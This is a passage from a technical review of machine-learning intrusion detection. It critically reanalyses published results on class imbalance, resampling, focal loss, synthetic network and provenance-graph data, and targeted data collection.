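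Later work has mostly explained this result rather than overturned it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, analysed mathematically how weights affect training as it approaches its final solution. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights can still affect performance on new data when training stops after a limited number of steps. The benefit then depends on how the weights change the distance between examples and the decision boundary, and on how well they correct the difference between the two environments. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of the experiments, including one with unequal numbers of photographs per class, and its results agreed with Byrd and Lipton's.

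None of this work used intrusion data, where attacks and benign events can have identical features. No network can fit all the labels in the group of 240 flows above, so weights would keep their effect there. Their effect should fade for a rare program that the network can easily tell apart from attacks. Copying an example is equivalent to giving it more weight, so the effect of copying should fade in the same way. A developer who wants more alerts from a large network can rely more safely on the threshold than on weights or copies.

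### Why resampling damages provenance graphs

Undersampling and oversampling treat examples as independent, but many host detectors classify a process partly by the files, connections and other processes linked to it in a provenance graph. In the small graph near the beginning, `bash` starts `uploader`, which reads a report and connects to another computer. If a developer discards half of the benign events at random, the chance that all three of these events remain is one in eight.

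A detector trained on such fragments learns that benign processes have about half as many links as they do. When it later monitors a machine with complete graphs, it may raise false alarms on ordinary processes because they have more links than the ones in its training data.

Copying a process damages the data in a different way. If the copy keeps its links to the same files, each file gains another reader, which changes the surroundings of every other process that uses the file. If the copy gets its own files, it shares nothing with the rest of the machine. SMOTE makes no sense for individual events, because nothing lies halfway between reading a file and opening a connection.

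It is safer to keep the graph complete and change only how training errors are counted. The detector can calculate every node's features from the full graph, then give errors on compiler processes more weight or leave errors on some web server processes out of the total. A developer can also resample whole time windows, which keeps each window intact, but a window chosen for its compiler activity also contains everything else that ran at the time.

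Some network detectors have a similar problem because they read flows in sequence. One tested by Alemayehu and colleagues reads 16 flows at a time, so discarding benign flows changes which flows it reads together.

### Trials on intrusion data

Resampling a dataset before splitting it distorts the test results. Suppose a researcher turns each attack flow into ten identical ones and then randomly puts 70% of the data in the training set. Each copy in the test set then has a 99.998% chance (1 − 0.3⁹) of having an identical copy in the training set. SMOTE before the split also contaminates the test, because it mixes features into the training data from flows that end up in the test set. Random undersampling before the split doesn't leak information this way, but it raises the share of attacks in the test set, which makes precision look better.

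All the trials below drew their training and test data from the same dataset, so they show at most how resampling works in a familiar environment.

#### Focal loss with and without oversampling

Sutradhar and Venkatesh trained a neural network on NSL-KDD and oversampled only after splitting the data. The table shows their results for U2R, the rare attacks in which an ordinary user tries to gain administrator rights. All four models used focal loss. Borderline-SMOTE and ADASYN are variants of SMOTE that add more examples in areas where the classes are hard to separate. The counts are calculated from the published precision and recall.

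| Oversampling | U2R records caught, of 50 | Other records labelled U2R | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 8 | 79% | 0.70 |
| Borderline-SMOTE | 41 | 59 | 41% | 0.55 |
| SMOTE | 42 | 123 | 25% | 0.39 |
| ADASYN | 45 | 206 | 18% | 0.30 |

Each method caught more attacks but also mislabelled many more of the other records, as lowering the threshold would. The same happened with R2L attacks (break-ins from another computer), where SMOTE raised recall from 80% to 95% but lowered precision from 89% to 69%. Sutradhar and Venkatesh conclude that focal loss alone is enough, but F1 at one threshold can't show whether oversampling made the ranking worse.

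The experiment also doesn't establish that focal loss helps. The baseline "without oversampling" and without focal loss has the same figures as a model trained on SMOTE data, so the paper seems to have no model trained without either technique. Results also varied a lot between runs. Two models with focal loss, SMOTE and apparently the same settings mislabelled 60 and 123 records from other classes as U2R.

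The test set was also fairly easy. Its 29,704 records are a fifth of NSL-KDD's official training and test files combined, which suggests the researchers merged the two files and split them again. If so, the training data would also have included the 17 attack types that normally appear only in the test file.

Swetha and Shelke (2026), in *Handling Class Imbalance in Federated Learning for Cyber-Physical Attack Detection*, reached the opposite conclusion about combining the methods. In federated learning, several sites train a model on their own data and send only its parameters to a central server, which merges them. Swetha and Shelke simulated three sites with parts of CIC-IDS2017 that contained infiltration, distributed denial of service and port scans. They copied port-scan examples only in the third site's training data.

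| Training | Precision on port scans | Recall on port scans | F1 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96.8% |
| Focal loss | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 97.1% |
| Oversampling | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 97.4% |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 97.7% |

Differences between the two models partly reconcile these results. The untreated federated model never recognised a port scan, so anything that raised attack scores could help. Sutradhar and Venkatesh's model already caught most U2R attacks with focal loss alone, and oversampling raised its attack scores too far. Training length may also matter, because the federated models trained for only ten rounds of five passes through the data, and reweighting has most effect early in training.

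Moving the threshold may not explain the whole improvement in the federated test, because Swetha and Shelke also report a larger area under the precision-recall curve for the combined method. Their paper describes the test set as balanced in one place and unbalanced in another. It must be unbalanced, because the untreated model misses every port scan and is still 96.8% accurate, which is possible only if port scans make up at most 3.2% of the test. Port scans are the third-largest class in the full dataset by Bulavas and colleagues' count, so their rarity in the test must come from how Swetha and Shelke selected the data.

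#### Older results by class

Bulavas and colleagues give before-and-after results for three rare attacks in LITNET-2020, a dataset from the Lithuanian academic network. They undersampled the common classes before splitting the data in half and applied SMOTE only to the training half.

| Attack | Precision of neural network before SMOTE | Precision after SMOTE |
|---|---|---|
| Reaper worm | 0 | 0.778 |
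| Spam botnet | 0.631 | 0.912 |
| Blaster worm | 0 | 0.285 |

SMOTE enabled the network to detect two attacks that it had previously missed completely. But the early undersampling, which cut the benign flows from 24.3 million to 0.7 million, inflated the precision. The published scores imply that the network recognised about 94 of the 100 Blaster flows in the test and wrongly labelled about 240 other flows as Blaster. If those 240 were all benign, the full benign traffic would have produced about 8,200 such errors, and precision would have been about 1%. Bulavas and colleagues note that some rare classes were easy to learn from few records, and that SMOTE helped little where classes overlapped.

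Dong and colleagues compared a neural network trained on the original, imbalanced data with two trained on balanced data. The networks differed only in their training data. The table gives recall for each class in KDD99, the predecessor of NSL-KDD, and in CIC-IDS2017.

| Dataset and class | Share of training data | Untreated | Oversampled | Undersampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD99: benign | 19.9% | 0% | 12% | 46% |
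| KDD99: denial of service | 79.3% | 100% | 83% | 84% |
| KDD99: probing | 0.8% | 15% | 75% | 34% |
| KDD99: R2L | 0.02% | 6% | 19% | 30% |
| KDD99: U2R | 0.001% | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| CIC-IDS2017: benign | 81.6% | 91% | 95% | 55% |
| CIC-IDS2017: denial of service | 7.3% | 64% | 53% | 59% |
| CIC-IDS2017: distributed denial of service | 4.3% | 80% | 76% | 11% |
| CIC-IDS2017: infiltration | 6.4% | 62% | 54% | 58% |
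| CIC-IDS2017: brute force | 0.4% | 5% | 2% | 27% |

Balancing raised average recall on KDD99 from 24% to 38% with oversampling and to 40% with undersampling. On CIC-IDS2017, it lowered average recall from 60% to 55% with oversampling and to 42% with undersampling. The KDD99 model was very weak before balancing and recognised no benign traffic. On CIC-IDS2017, Dong and colleagues found many attack records in both the training and test sets, so the network trained without balancing could do well by memorising them.

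Undersampling on CIC-IDS2017 raised recall for brute-force attacks, a rare class, from 5% to 27%, but it also raised the share of benign flows wrongly labelled as attacks from 9% to 45%. The test set has 361,399 benign flows, so undersampling led to about 130,000 more false alarms and only about 750 more correctly labelled brute-force flows.

Dong and colleagues' own remedy adds a loss penalty for confusing benign traffic with any attack. It had the highest average recall on both datasets (45% and 62%). But it doesn't address imbalance among attack types, and the network recognised no U2R attacks and only 4% of brute-force attacks.

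#### A test too easy to separate the methods

The widest comparison is *Addressing Class Imbalance in Intrusion Detection* (Shanmugam, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2024). It combined several classifiers with random undersampling, random oversampling, SMOTE and ADASYN, and added methods with built-in weights or resampling. It used a single attack type from CIC-DDoS2019, in which benign flows are the rare class, at ratios from 1:10 to 1:1,000. Every method had an F1 above 0.98 at every ratio, so this comparison is the least useful for deciding which method works best.

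With 1,000 attack flows for every benign one, flagging every flow would give an F1 of 0.9995 if attacks are the positive class. The geometric mean of the two classes' recall is more informative, and it ranged from 0.9977 to 0.9998. If all the errors were on benign flows, the worst method misclassified about 15 of the 3,223 benign flows and the best about one. The paper doesn't include a model trained on the original imbalanced data for comparison, so the resampling may have been unnecessary. It also doesn't give results by class or state whether resampling came before the split into ten folds. The researchers removed addresses and timestamps but don't mention removing port numbers, which the models could have used as a shortcut.

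### The missing test on another network

A search of arXiv preprints posted since 2024 found no study that trained the same model with and without resampling and tested both versions on another dataset. Older papers and journal articles may contain one. Campos undersampled the majority class and reported transfer results, but did not include results for the same models trained without undersampling.

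Some claims of generalisation rest on models retrained for each dataset. *From Detection to Response* (2026) reports accuracies of 99.84% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and 95.30% on UNSW-NB15 in a section on "cross-dataset generalization". The researchers adjusted the loss weights and oversampling for the second dataset, so they apparently trained a new model on it. Bulavas and colleagues also call their method resistant to a change of dataset, but they trained separately on each of their three datasets. Such results show that a procedure works on several datasets, but not that a trained detector works on a new network.

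Without a direct test, the threshold argument suggests roughly what to expect. Campos's XGBoost model missed most attacks when transferred to the 2018 data but raised very few false alarms, so it could probably catch more attacks with a lower threshold or a higher weight on attacks. By contrast, on TON_IoT, Hossain and colleagues' random forest flagged benign flows more often than attacks, so a higher weight on attacks would mostly have made it flag more of both.

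## Synthetic training data

Generative models learn from data to produce new examples, such as network flows and provenance graphs. Unlike resampling and reweighting, they might add behaviour that the recordings lack. Whether the new examples help a detector on an unfamiliar machine depends on the data the generator learned from.

### Generated flow records

Many generators for flow records are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which consist of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers z into a record G(z). The discriminator receives real and generated records and outputs D(x), the probability that record x is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase, and the generator to reduce, the value of

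average of ln D(x) over real records + average of ln(1 − D(G(z))) over generated records

SMOTE places new flows on straight lines between existing ones, whereas a GAN can learn more complicated relationships among features, at least approximately.

*Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection* (Basuki and Kurniasih, 2026) trains a separate GAN on each of three rare attack classes in CIC-IDS2017 and adds the generated flows to the training data of a transformer, a neural network that interprets each feature in the context of the others. The last column below gives the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the generated values would have to move to match the real ones.

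| Class | Real training flows | Training flows after generation | Distance from real flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web attacks | 1,744 | 6,000 | 0.9 |
| Botnet | 1,565 | 6,000 | 0.9 |
| Infiltration | 29 | 6,000 | 8.6 |

With generated flows, F1 on web attacks rose from 0.29 to 0.61, and the average F1 over all eight classes rose from 82.96% to 86.50%. The web attack gain alone adds 4 percentage points to the average (0.32 / 8), but the average rose by only 3.5 points, so F1 on the other seven classes must have fallen slightly overall. The average is unstable because the test set contains only seven infiltration flows. Catching six of them instead of five, with no false alarms, would raise it by about one point.

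The generator failed on infiltration because 29 examples were too few to learn from. Basuki and Kurniasih instead copied the real flows and added a little random noise, which reduced the distance between generated and real flows from 8.6 to 0.03. The distance fell because the copies hardly differ from the originals, so a low distance shows that generated flows resemble the recording, but not that they contain anything new.

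The experiment also can't show that generation works better than simpler methods. It compared the transformer trained with no added flows, with GAN flows for all three classes, and with GAN flows for two classes and noisy copies for infiltration. Copying the web attacks, or lowering the threshold for them, might have worked equally well. Training and test flows came from a random split of one dataset, so the web attacks in both probably came from the same campaigns.

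GANs can also produce less variety than their training data, a failure called mode collapse. *TIPSO-GAN* (Akpaku, Chen and Ofoeda, 2026) cites studies that found mode collapse in 20–35% of cases on security data, particularly for rare attacks. It also describes existing GANs as unable to generalise beyond their training distribution. The paper's own GAN-based detector had an F1 of about 99% within each of three datasets and 79–83% between datasets, a smaller loss than in most of the transfer tests described earlier. However, the detector also uses a pretrained network and focal loss, so the result doesn't show how much the generator contributed.

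For benign traffic, a simpler model may work better than a GAN. *A Tale of Two Methods* compares GANs with a Bayesian network, which models the probability of each feature given a few others. The Bayesian network produced substantially more realistic and useful traffic with less computation.

Language models can also generate flow records. *A Generative AI Method for Minority Class Handling in Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses a GAN to generate half of its synthetic attacks and a small version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on flow records written as text, to generate the other half. GPT-2 was pretrained on ordinary text, which contains little about the packet counts of a particular attack. Pretraining is more likely to help with host data, which includes the names of programs and files.

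### How ProvSyn generates a provenance graph

ProvSyn, which Huang and colleagues used to raise node-type entropy, generates whole provenance graphs in three steps. They first posted it in June 2025, and the figures below come from a later revision.

1. Sampling. ProvSyn cuts 20,000 small subgraphs out of a real recording. Each starts from a seed node and includes related events within a limited time window, among them later effects of the seed's activity.
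2. Structure. It writes each subgraph as a sequence of typed nodes and edges. A recurrent neural network learns to predict the next item in the sequence and then generates new sequences. Rules block impossible edges. An edge from a file to a process can be a read, for example, but not a write.
3. Names. A language model with three billion parameters, Llama 3.2, names the processes and files along each path through the new graph.

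To prepare the language model for the third step, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 20,000 paths from real recordings. They hid all the names in half of these paths and some of the names in the other half. Here is an invented example of a path before and after naming:

```
file ?            --execute-->  process ?    --write-->  file ?
file /usr/bin/top --execute-->  process top  --write-->  file top_procs.txt
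```

The model names one path at a time. If a later path passes through the same process, that process keeps the name `top`, which helps the model name the other nodes on the path. Naming 1,000 graphs took 2.8 hours with eight copies of the model. ProvSyn generates the order of events but not their timestamps.

Huang and colleagues compared ProvSyn's graphs with graphs built from logs that four general language models, including GPT-5.1, wrote from examples. ProvSyn's graphs were closer to real ones on most measures of structure. They also scored each generated name by its similarity to the closest real name in the same recording, with 1 meaning identical. Process names scored between 0.18 and 0.69, and file names between 0 and 0.30.

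This measure is awkward for a method meant to widen coverage because it gives a low score to plausible programs that never occur in the recording, just as it does to meaningless names. A generator could get a perfect score by using only names from the recording.

All of the generated graphs were "novel" only in the sense that none was part of a reference graph or contained one. A graph of a familiar backup program reading an unusual combination of files could meet this condition.

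### Results for four detectors

Huang and colleagues added the generated graphs to the training data as separate groups of nodes and treated them as benign. They tested four detectors on six DARPA recordings. The table gives node-type entropy and each detector's balanced accuracy before and after the addition. H201 and H501 are two OpTC computers.

| Recording | Entropy | NodLink | Flash | Magic | Velox |
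|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS E3 | 0.34 → 0.64 | 0.75 → 0.84 | 0.50 → 0.59 | 0.73 → 0.80 | 0.50 → 0.51 |
| THEIA E3 | 0.91 → 0.92 | 0.47 → 0.53 | 0.44 → 0.53 | 0.57 → 0.72 | 0.57 → 0.55 |
| ClearScope E5 | 0.30 → 0.41 | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.48 → 0.57 | 0.48 → 0.61 | 0.52 → 0.59 |
| THEIA E5 | 0.24 → 0.59 | 0.73 → 0.80 | 0.35 → 0.60 | 0.69 → 0.76 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| OpTC H201 | 0.43 → 0.70 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.17 → 0.55 | 0.27 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
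| OpTC H501 | 0.41 → 0.58 | 0.70 → 0.72 | 0.26 → 0.46 | 0.26 → 0.63 | 0.50 → 0.50 |

Balanced accuracy rose in 19 of the 24 cases and fell in one, Velox on THEIA E3. On THEIA E5, NodLink's balanced accuracy rose, but its F-score fell from 0.00116 to 0.00103.

Huang and colleagues attribute the improvements to less imbalance and more diverse training data. The entropy figures offer little support for the imbalance explanation. On THEIA E3, entropy hardly changed, yet balanced accuracy rose by an average of 0.07 across the four detectors. On CADETS, entropy rose by 0.30 and the average gain was about the same.

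#### The gain of 0.38

The largest gain, which Huang and colleagues give in their abstract, is 0.38, from Flash on OpTC H201, where balanced accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55. Flash went from being wrong most of the time to being slightly better than guessing. Reversing every decision of the original detector would have given 0.83, far above the 0.55 achieved by adding synthetic graphs. An operator couldn't have known to do this without labelled attacks, but the score of 0.17 shows that the original model separated the two classes but swapped their labels.

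The other published scores imply that, without synthetic graphs, Flash caught about 2% of the malicious nodes and flagged about two thirds of the benign ones. With them, it still flagged at least a quarter of the benign nodes, and only about one alert in 390 was correct.

Much of the overall improvement came from the ten of 24 cases in which the original detector was below chance. Balanced accuracy rose by an average of 0.17 in those cases and 0.04 in the other 14. If the generated graphs had only added noise, scores above 0.5 should have fallen towards 0.5. Most rose instead, including Magic's on THEIA E3, so the added data probably helped some detectors.

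#### From scores to alerts

The F-scores show that these detectors are far from practical use. In 20 of the 24 cases, F1 was below 0.01 both before and after adding synthetic data. Most of the exceptions are for Velox, which raises so few alerts that the underlying counts can be worked out from the published scores.

| Recording | Malicious nodes | Caught by Velox | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
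| CADETS E3 | 68 | 0 → 2 | 2 → about 1,080 |
| THEIA E3 | 118 | 16 → 12 | 452 → 41 |
| ClearScope E5 | 51 | 2 → 9 | 30 → 43 |
| THEIA E5 | 69 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 0 |

The ClearScope result is the most encouraging, with seven more malicious nodes caught and 13 more false alarms. Balanced accuracy fell on THEIA E3, but many operators would accept missing four more malicious nodes to get 411 fewer false alarms. On CADETS, every published measure improved, although two more correct alerts came with over 1,000 more false ones.

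The change on CADETS may have nothing to do with the synthetic graphs. When Moon and colleagues tested Velox, changing only the random seed sometimes had a similar effect. Huang and colleagues report one figure per case, so readers can't separate the effect of the new data from such variation. They also ran the detectors in PIDSMaker, so test labels may have influenced the results.

Some of the Matthews coefficients must be wrong, because the coefficient always lies between −1 and 1. According to the table's caption, the printed values are multiplied by 1,000. Dividing by 1,000 gives 1.446 for NodLink on OpTC H201 with synthetic graphs and −1.883 for Magic on the same computer without them. NodLink's other scores imply a coefficient of about 0.08 both with and without synthetic graphs.

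Six further coefficients are missing. The caption attributes such gaps to the detector giving every node the same verdict, but the other scores show that each of these detectors gave both verdicts. An arithmetic error could explain both problems. The formula multiplies four large counts, and for detectors that raise many alerts, the product can exceed the maximum for a standard 64-bit integer. The balanced accuracies don't depend on this product.

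### Can a generator supply a missing program?

ProvSyn's training graphs and the detectors' test data come from the same six recordings. The experiment therefore tests the detectors on later days from a familiar machine, and can't show whether synthetic graphs help on a different one.

There is also a reason in principle to expect little help with a coverage gap. Suppose that a generator learns only from head office recordings. It can produce new combinations of the accounting program, the backup program and the web server, but nothing in its training data indicates which files a drawing program opens. Information theory gives this a precise form. Let D be the head office data, S the synthetic data and B the behaviour at the branch. The generator makes S from D and random numbers, so

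I(S; B) ≤ I(D; B)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Synthetic data can't reveal more about the branch than the recordings already do.

The inequality limits the information in generated data, but the data can still be useful. New combinations may stop a model from memorising details, or happen to match what familiar programs do at the branch. These combinations can also be harmful. Suppose the recording contains a word processor that opens documents and an administration tool that starts a command shell. A generator might combine them into a word processor that starts a command shell, which is a common sign of a malicious document. ProvSyn's rules would allow this edge because they check only the types of the two nodes. The detector would learn to accept the edge as benign.

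#### Outside knowledge from a language model

A pretrained language model weakens the objection, because its training text covers many programs that do not appear in the recordings. If W is that text, the upper limit on I(S; B) becomes I(D, W; B), which can be higher than I(D; B). For example, the text might include the name of a popular drawing program and the type of file it saves.

ProvSyn makes little use of this possibility. It generates a graph's structure before the language model adds names, so a drawing program's name would be attached to activity patterned after some other program. Fine-tuning also trains the model to produce names like those in the recording. Huang and colleagues introduced fine-tuning because, in their view, language models don't know the typical names in provenance graphs and give simplistic answers when prompted directly.

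New names cannot explain all of the improvements. Magic had the second-largest average gain of the four detectors, but it normally uses only the types of nodes and edges. Its gain must therefore have come from the generated structure or from having more data.

In *ProvCreator*, Wang, Klancher and colleagues (2025) use the same language model but leave more room for outside knowledge. Their model generates structure, names and command lines together, in the order of events, and a user can prompt it with a particular command. They trained it on about 50,000 graphs of PowerShell, a Windows command shell, and 7,900 of the Firefox browser, all from computers in everyday use in their laboratory.

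Between 94% and 99% of the generated names and addresses had a valid format, although a valid path can still point to a file that no program would open. Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise which command had produced a graph. Classifiers trained on synthetic graphs reached 65–70% of the F1 of those trained on real graphs, apparently when tested on synthetic graphs, and did worse on real ones. The generated graphs were a poor substitute even for two programs with thousands of real examples. Both programs were in the training data, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could generate graphs for a program that its training data covered only in text.

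To test this directly, researchers would remove one program, such as Firefox, from the recordings used to train both the generator and the detector. They would then prompt the generator for Firefox activity, add the results to the detector's training data and measure how often the detector flags real Firefox events. Comparing five versions of the training data would distinguish between the possible explanations.

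| Added to the training data | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | False alarms caused by the gap |
| Copies of real graphs from other programs | Effect of more data alone |
| Graphs from a generator without pretraining | Effect of recombining recorded behaviour |
| Graphs from the pretrained generator | Effect of outside knowledge |
| Real Firefox graphs | Best result to hope for |

If outside knowledge helps, the fourth version should cause clearly fewer false alarms than the third. The researchers would also need to check that the detector still catches attacks, since it could avoid false alarms by accepting almost anything. The recordings should be private, because DARPA's have been public for years and the language model may have learned from text about them. Huang and colleagues compared structure generators, language model sizes and ways of hiding names, but judged them by how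 realistic the output was, not by how well detectors performed.

### Synthetic security logs

In 2026, two companies described their own tools for generating synthetic logs, which bring in outside knowledge more deliberately. Neither company reported training a detector on the synthetic logs and testing it on real ones.

Microsoft's security researchers generate attack logs from written descriptions of what an attacker does. The input names a technique from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, and a specific action, such as using the Windows program `forfiles` to run a disguised command. The output is a series of log entries with process names, parent processes and command lines. The researchers tried three methods:

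- expert-written prompts for a single language model
- three cooperating language-model agents, of which one writes the logs, one evaluates them and one suggests improvements
- reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for output close to real logs

The agents produced the best logs. The main measure was recall, the share of expected log entries that another language model judged the generated logs to contain. Recall doesn't fall when a generator adds entries that no real attack would leave. The judge also accepted loose matches, such as `forfiles.exe` for the full path to that program.

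Microsoft's researchers acknowledge that the agents' logs still differ noticeably from real ones in paths, command-line arguments and service names, which limits their use in testing detectors. A detector trained on these logs could learn to recognise how the generator writes paths instead of recognising the attack. Reinforcement learning might make the logs more exact, but the researchers found that it would need a substantial amount of labelled data, which synthetic logs are supposed to replace.

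These logs contain only attacks. They could give a supervised detector examples of techniques missing from its training recordings, but they can't reduce an anomaly detector's false alarms on unfamiliar benign programs.

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, generates benign activity as well. Its open-source tool EvidenceForge uses a language model only to help a person write a scenario, which lists the computers, users, network layout and any attack. An ordinary program then produces logs in more than 20 formats from one shared record of each event, so a process has the same identifier in all of them. The program also adds events that must come first, such as the address lookup before a connection.

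The background activity includes backups, monitoring tools, web browsing, commands suited to each user's role, and harmless events that look suspicious. User activity comes in bursts, with a peak on Monday mornings and very little at weekends, so it should be less regular than a script that repeats the same job every hour.

A developer who knows that the branch office uses a drawing program could in principle add it to such a scenario. Someone would still have to specify which files the program opens, which processes it starts and which servers it contacts, and the most reliable way to find out is to record the program in use. Cisco Talos recommends the tool for training analysts and testing detection rules, and lists machine learning training data among its uses, but doesn't regard its logs as a substitute for real ones. El Mahdaouy and colleagues reach the same conclusion about network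 traffic, and suggest combining generated data with methods that adapt a detector to its new environment.

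## Wider data collection, local adaptation and pretrained models

When a dataset lacks a program, developers can fill the gap by recording that program in use. They cannot record everything, so they also need to know which recordings would help most and how to handle behaviour they did not foresee.

### Using a model's mistakes to guide collection

A trained model can reveal what its training data lack. Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *In Search of netUnicorn*, propose a cycle of four steps:

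1. Train a detector on the current data.
2. Extract a small decision tree that imitates the detector, and see which features it relies on.
3. If a feature looks like a shortcut, find out what in the recording set-up caused it.
4. Change the set-up, record new data and start again.

Their software, netUnicorn, makes the fourth step easy. A researcher describes an experiment as a series of reusable tasks, such as starting a server or guessing passwords, and separately lists the machines that should run them. The same experiment can then run on a campus network or in a commercial cloud with few changes to the code.

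They tried the cycle on password guessing against a web service. The training data came from small computers spread around the University of California, Santa Barbara campus, and the test data came from machines in three commercial clouds. They trained two tree-based models and two neural networks.

| Round | Change to the recording set-up | Main feature the models used | F1 on campus | F1 in the clouds |
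|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Time-to-live | 1.0 | 0.56–0.66 |
| 1 | More varied machines | Server's initial TCP window | 0.97–1.0 | 0.61–0.78 |
| 2 | One connection per password guess, more varied benign tasks | Packet and segment sizes | 0.88–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 |

Time-to-live is a counter in each packet that every router reduces by one. In the first recording, packets from almost all benign machines had the same value because the campus network is flat. The models treated other values as a sign of attack, so most of their errors in the cloud environments were false alarms. This shortcut also reflected a gap in coverage, since the benign traffic had taken only one kind of route.

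The cloud network was not entirely unseen, because its test results helped to guide the data collection. Beltiukov and colleagues classed the TCP window as a shortcut partly because the models still did badly in the clouds. A developer without data from the new network would have to rely on expert judgement alone. The experiment also covers only one type of attack.

#### Collection compared with balancing

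Unlike the resampling trials described earlier, the same study also tested class balancing on another network. It used SYMPROD, a method related to SMOTE, to add examples until the classes were equal in size. The table gives the average F1 of the four models in the clouds.

| Training data | As collected | Balanced with SYMPROD | Suspect feature deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
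| Round 1 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Round 2 | 0.94 | 0.95 | |

Balancing changed the average by less than 0.02 in every round, while the two rounds of new data raised it by about 0.34. The share of attacks in the data also rose from 12% to 40% between the last two rounds, probably because each password guess now produced its own flow. This rise can't explain much of the improvement, because SYMPROD had already equalised the classes in the earlier rounds with almost no effect.

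Deleting the suspect feature was an easy alternative that worked for some models. After round 1, the two neural networks reached F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.89 with this method, but the tree-based models reached only 0.58 and 0.63. Collecting more data in the original way gave averages of 0.54 and 0.73.

Training on new attack data also helped. When the attacker switched from the password-guessing tool Patator to a similar one called Hydra, average F1 fell to about 0.85 because the models missed more attacks. Retraining on equal amounts of traffic from both tools raised average F1 to 0.93. Benign traffic is harder to vary. Beltiukov and colleagues note that generating representative benign traffic for a large company would require more complex infrastructure than theirs.

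#### Successors to netUnicorn

Later tools from the same group address part of that problem. NetReplica replays traffic recorded on production networks through an artificially congested link, and *Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (2025) describes how researchers can set properties such as the link's capacity. NetGent operates real applications, including YouTube and Zoom. In *Pramana*, Daneshamooz, Vuong and colleagues (2026) combine the two tools. A researcher describes the desired data in ordinary language, and a language model translates the description into a formal specification.

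Pramana's developers collected 255 descriptions of data that researchers had needed for 66 published papers. Their prototype can generate the data for 27% of these descriptions, while no earlier tool can do so for more than 11%. Its 22 application workflows could add variety to benign traffic, but the developers demonstrated it on congestion control, which regulates how fast computers send data. There are no results yet for a detector trained on Pramana's data.

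For the inspection half of the cycle, *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) proposes keeping a record of confirmed shortcuts and reliable traffic patterns, so that makers of later datasets don't have to rediscover them.

### Do new datasets widen benign activity?

Most recent datasets add attacks. For *CAM-LDS*, Landauer, Hotwagner and colleagues (2026) scripted seven attack scenarios on Linux machines, covering 81 techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue. They ran the attacks on an otherwise idle network so that almost every log entry would come from the attacker. CAM-LDS therefore helps with attack-type imbalance and gaps in attack coverage, but adds no benign workload.

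Their results show why one recording per technique is not enough. In three scenarios, the attacker ran the same command, `cat /etc/shadow`, to read the file of password hashes. The audit log contained the full command when the attacker used a remote desktop, but only the file name when the attacker used an implanted program. With a third method, the command appeared in the authentication log. A detector trained on one of these traces could miss the other two.

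Landauer and colleagues also compare 23 other datasets by number of techniques, type of logs and operating system, but not by the number or variety of benign programs. Dataset makers who compete on these criteria have little reason to include more varied benign activity.

*Multi-Source Cybersecurity Logs* (Niloy, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) contains system, network and browser logs from 800 benign sessions and 70 attack sessions on Windows computers. Each session lasts 20 minutes, giving about 267 hours of benign activity. This should widen coverage, although we can't tell from the number of sessions how many behaviour groups they contain. The attacks follow a fixed timetable, with the payload running after two minutes and a tunnel to the attacker opening after three. They also share a tunnelling service, so a model could learn to recognise the timing and the service instead of more general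 signs of attack.

Niloy and colleagues trained three small language models to label groups of seven events as normal or suspicious. Accuracy rose from about 8% before training to between 90% and 97% afterwards. Attacks make up 8% of sessions. If the same share of test groups were suspicious, labelling every group suspicious would give 8% accuracy and labelling every group normal would give 92%. Accuracy alone therefore can't show how much the models learned.

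Two tools let researchers make their own data. *ConCap* (Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues, 2025) runs a scripted attack between isolated containers (lightweight virtual computers), records the traffic and labels every flow as part of the attack. These flows are intended to be combined with benign traffic from the network that the detector will protect, which supplies the benign variety. This avoids attacking real equipment, which many organisations would not allow. *GothX* (2024) generates both legitimate and malicious traffic for connected devices. It can recreate an existing dataset with one setting changed, which would suit a controlled experiment on benign variety.

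### Labels for unusual but benign events

Benchmarks seldom separate unusual benign events from routine ones, so Bilot and colleagues call for labels that mark the unusual events, or at least for records of when maintenance took place and which workload was running.

Here is what such labels could reveal about two invented detectors, tested on 99,500 routine benign events and 500 unusual ones.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
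|---|---|---|
| Routine events flagged | 100 (0.1%) | 490 (0.5%) |
| Unusual events flagged | 400 (80%) | 10 (2%) |
| Overall false positive rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The two detectors look identical when all benign events share one label, but on a machine where the unusual events make up a fifth of all activity, A would flag about 16% of benign events and B about 0.8%.

These labels would help researchers measure within-class imbalance but would not reduce it. They would also be hard to define because normal behaviour differs between machines and changes over time, as Bilot and colleagues point out. An update may be unusual on one computer but happen nightly on another. Maintenance records avoid some of this difficulty because they show what happened, and researchers can then calculate how rare it was.

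### Training at each site

An organisation can avoid much of the transfer problem by training a detector on recordings from the machine it will protect. These recordings include the branch office's drawing program and represent every program in proportion to its local activity. In the tests between hosts described earlier, training on the same machine gave better average results on Windows but not on Linux, where the local data varied too little.

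Local data can also miss rare activity. If the accounting program runs on one day each quarter, a two-week recording has about a 15% chance of including it. Recording for a whole quarter would capture it, but the machine would lack a trained detector during that time, and its software might change before the recording ended.

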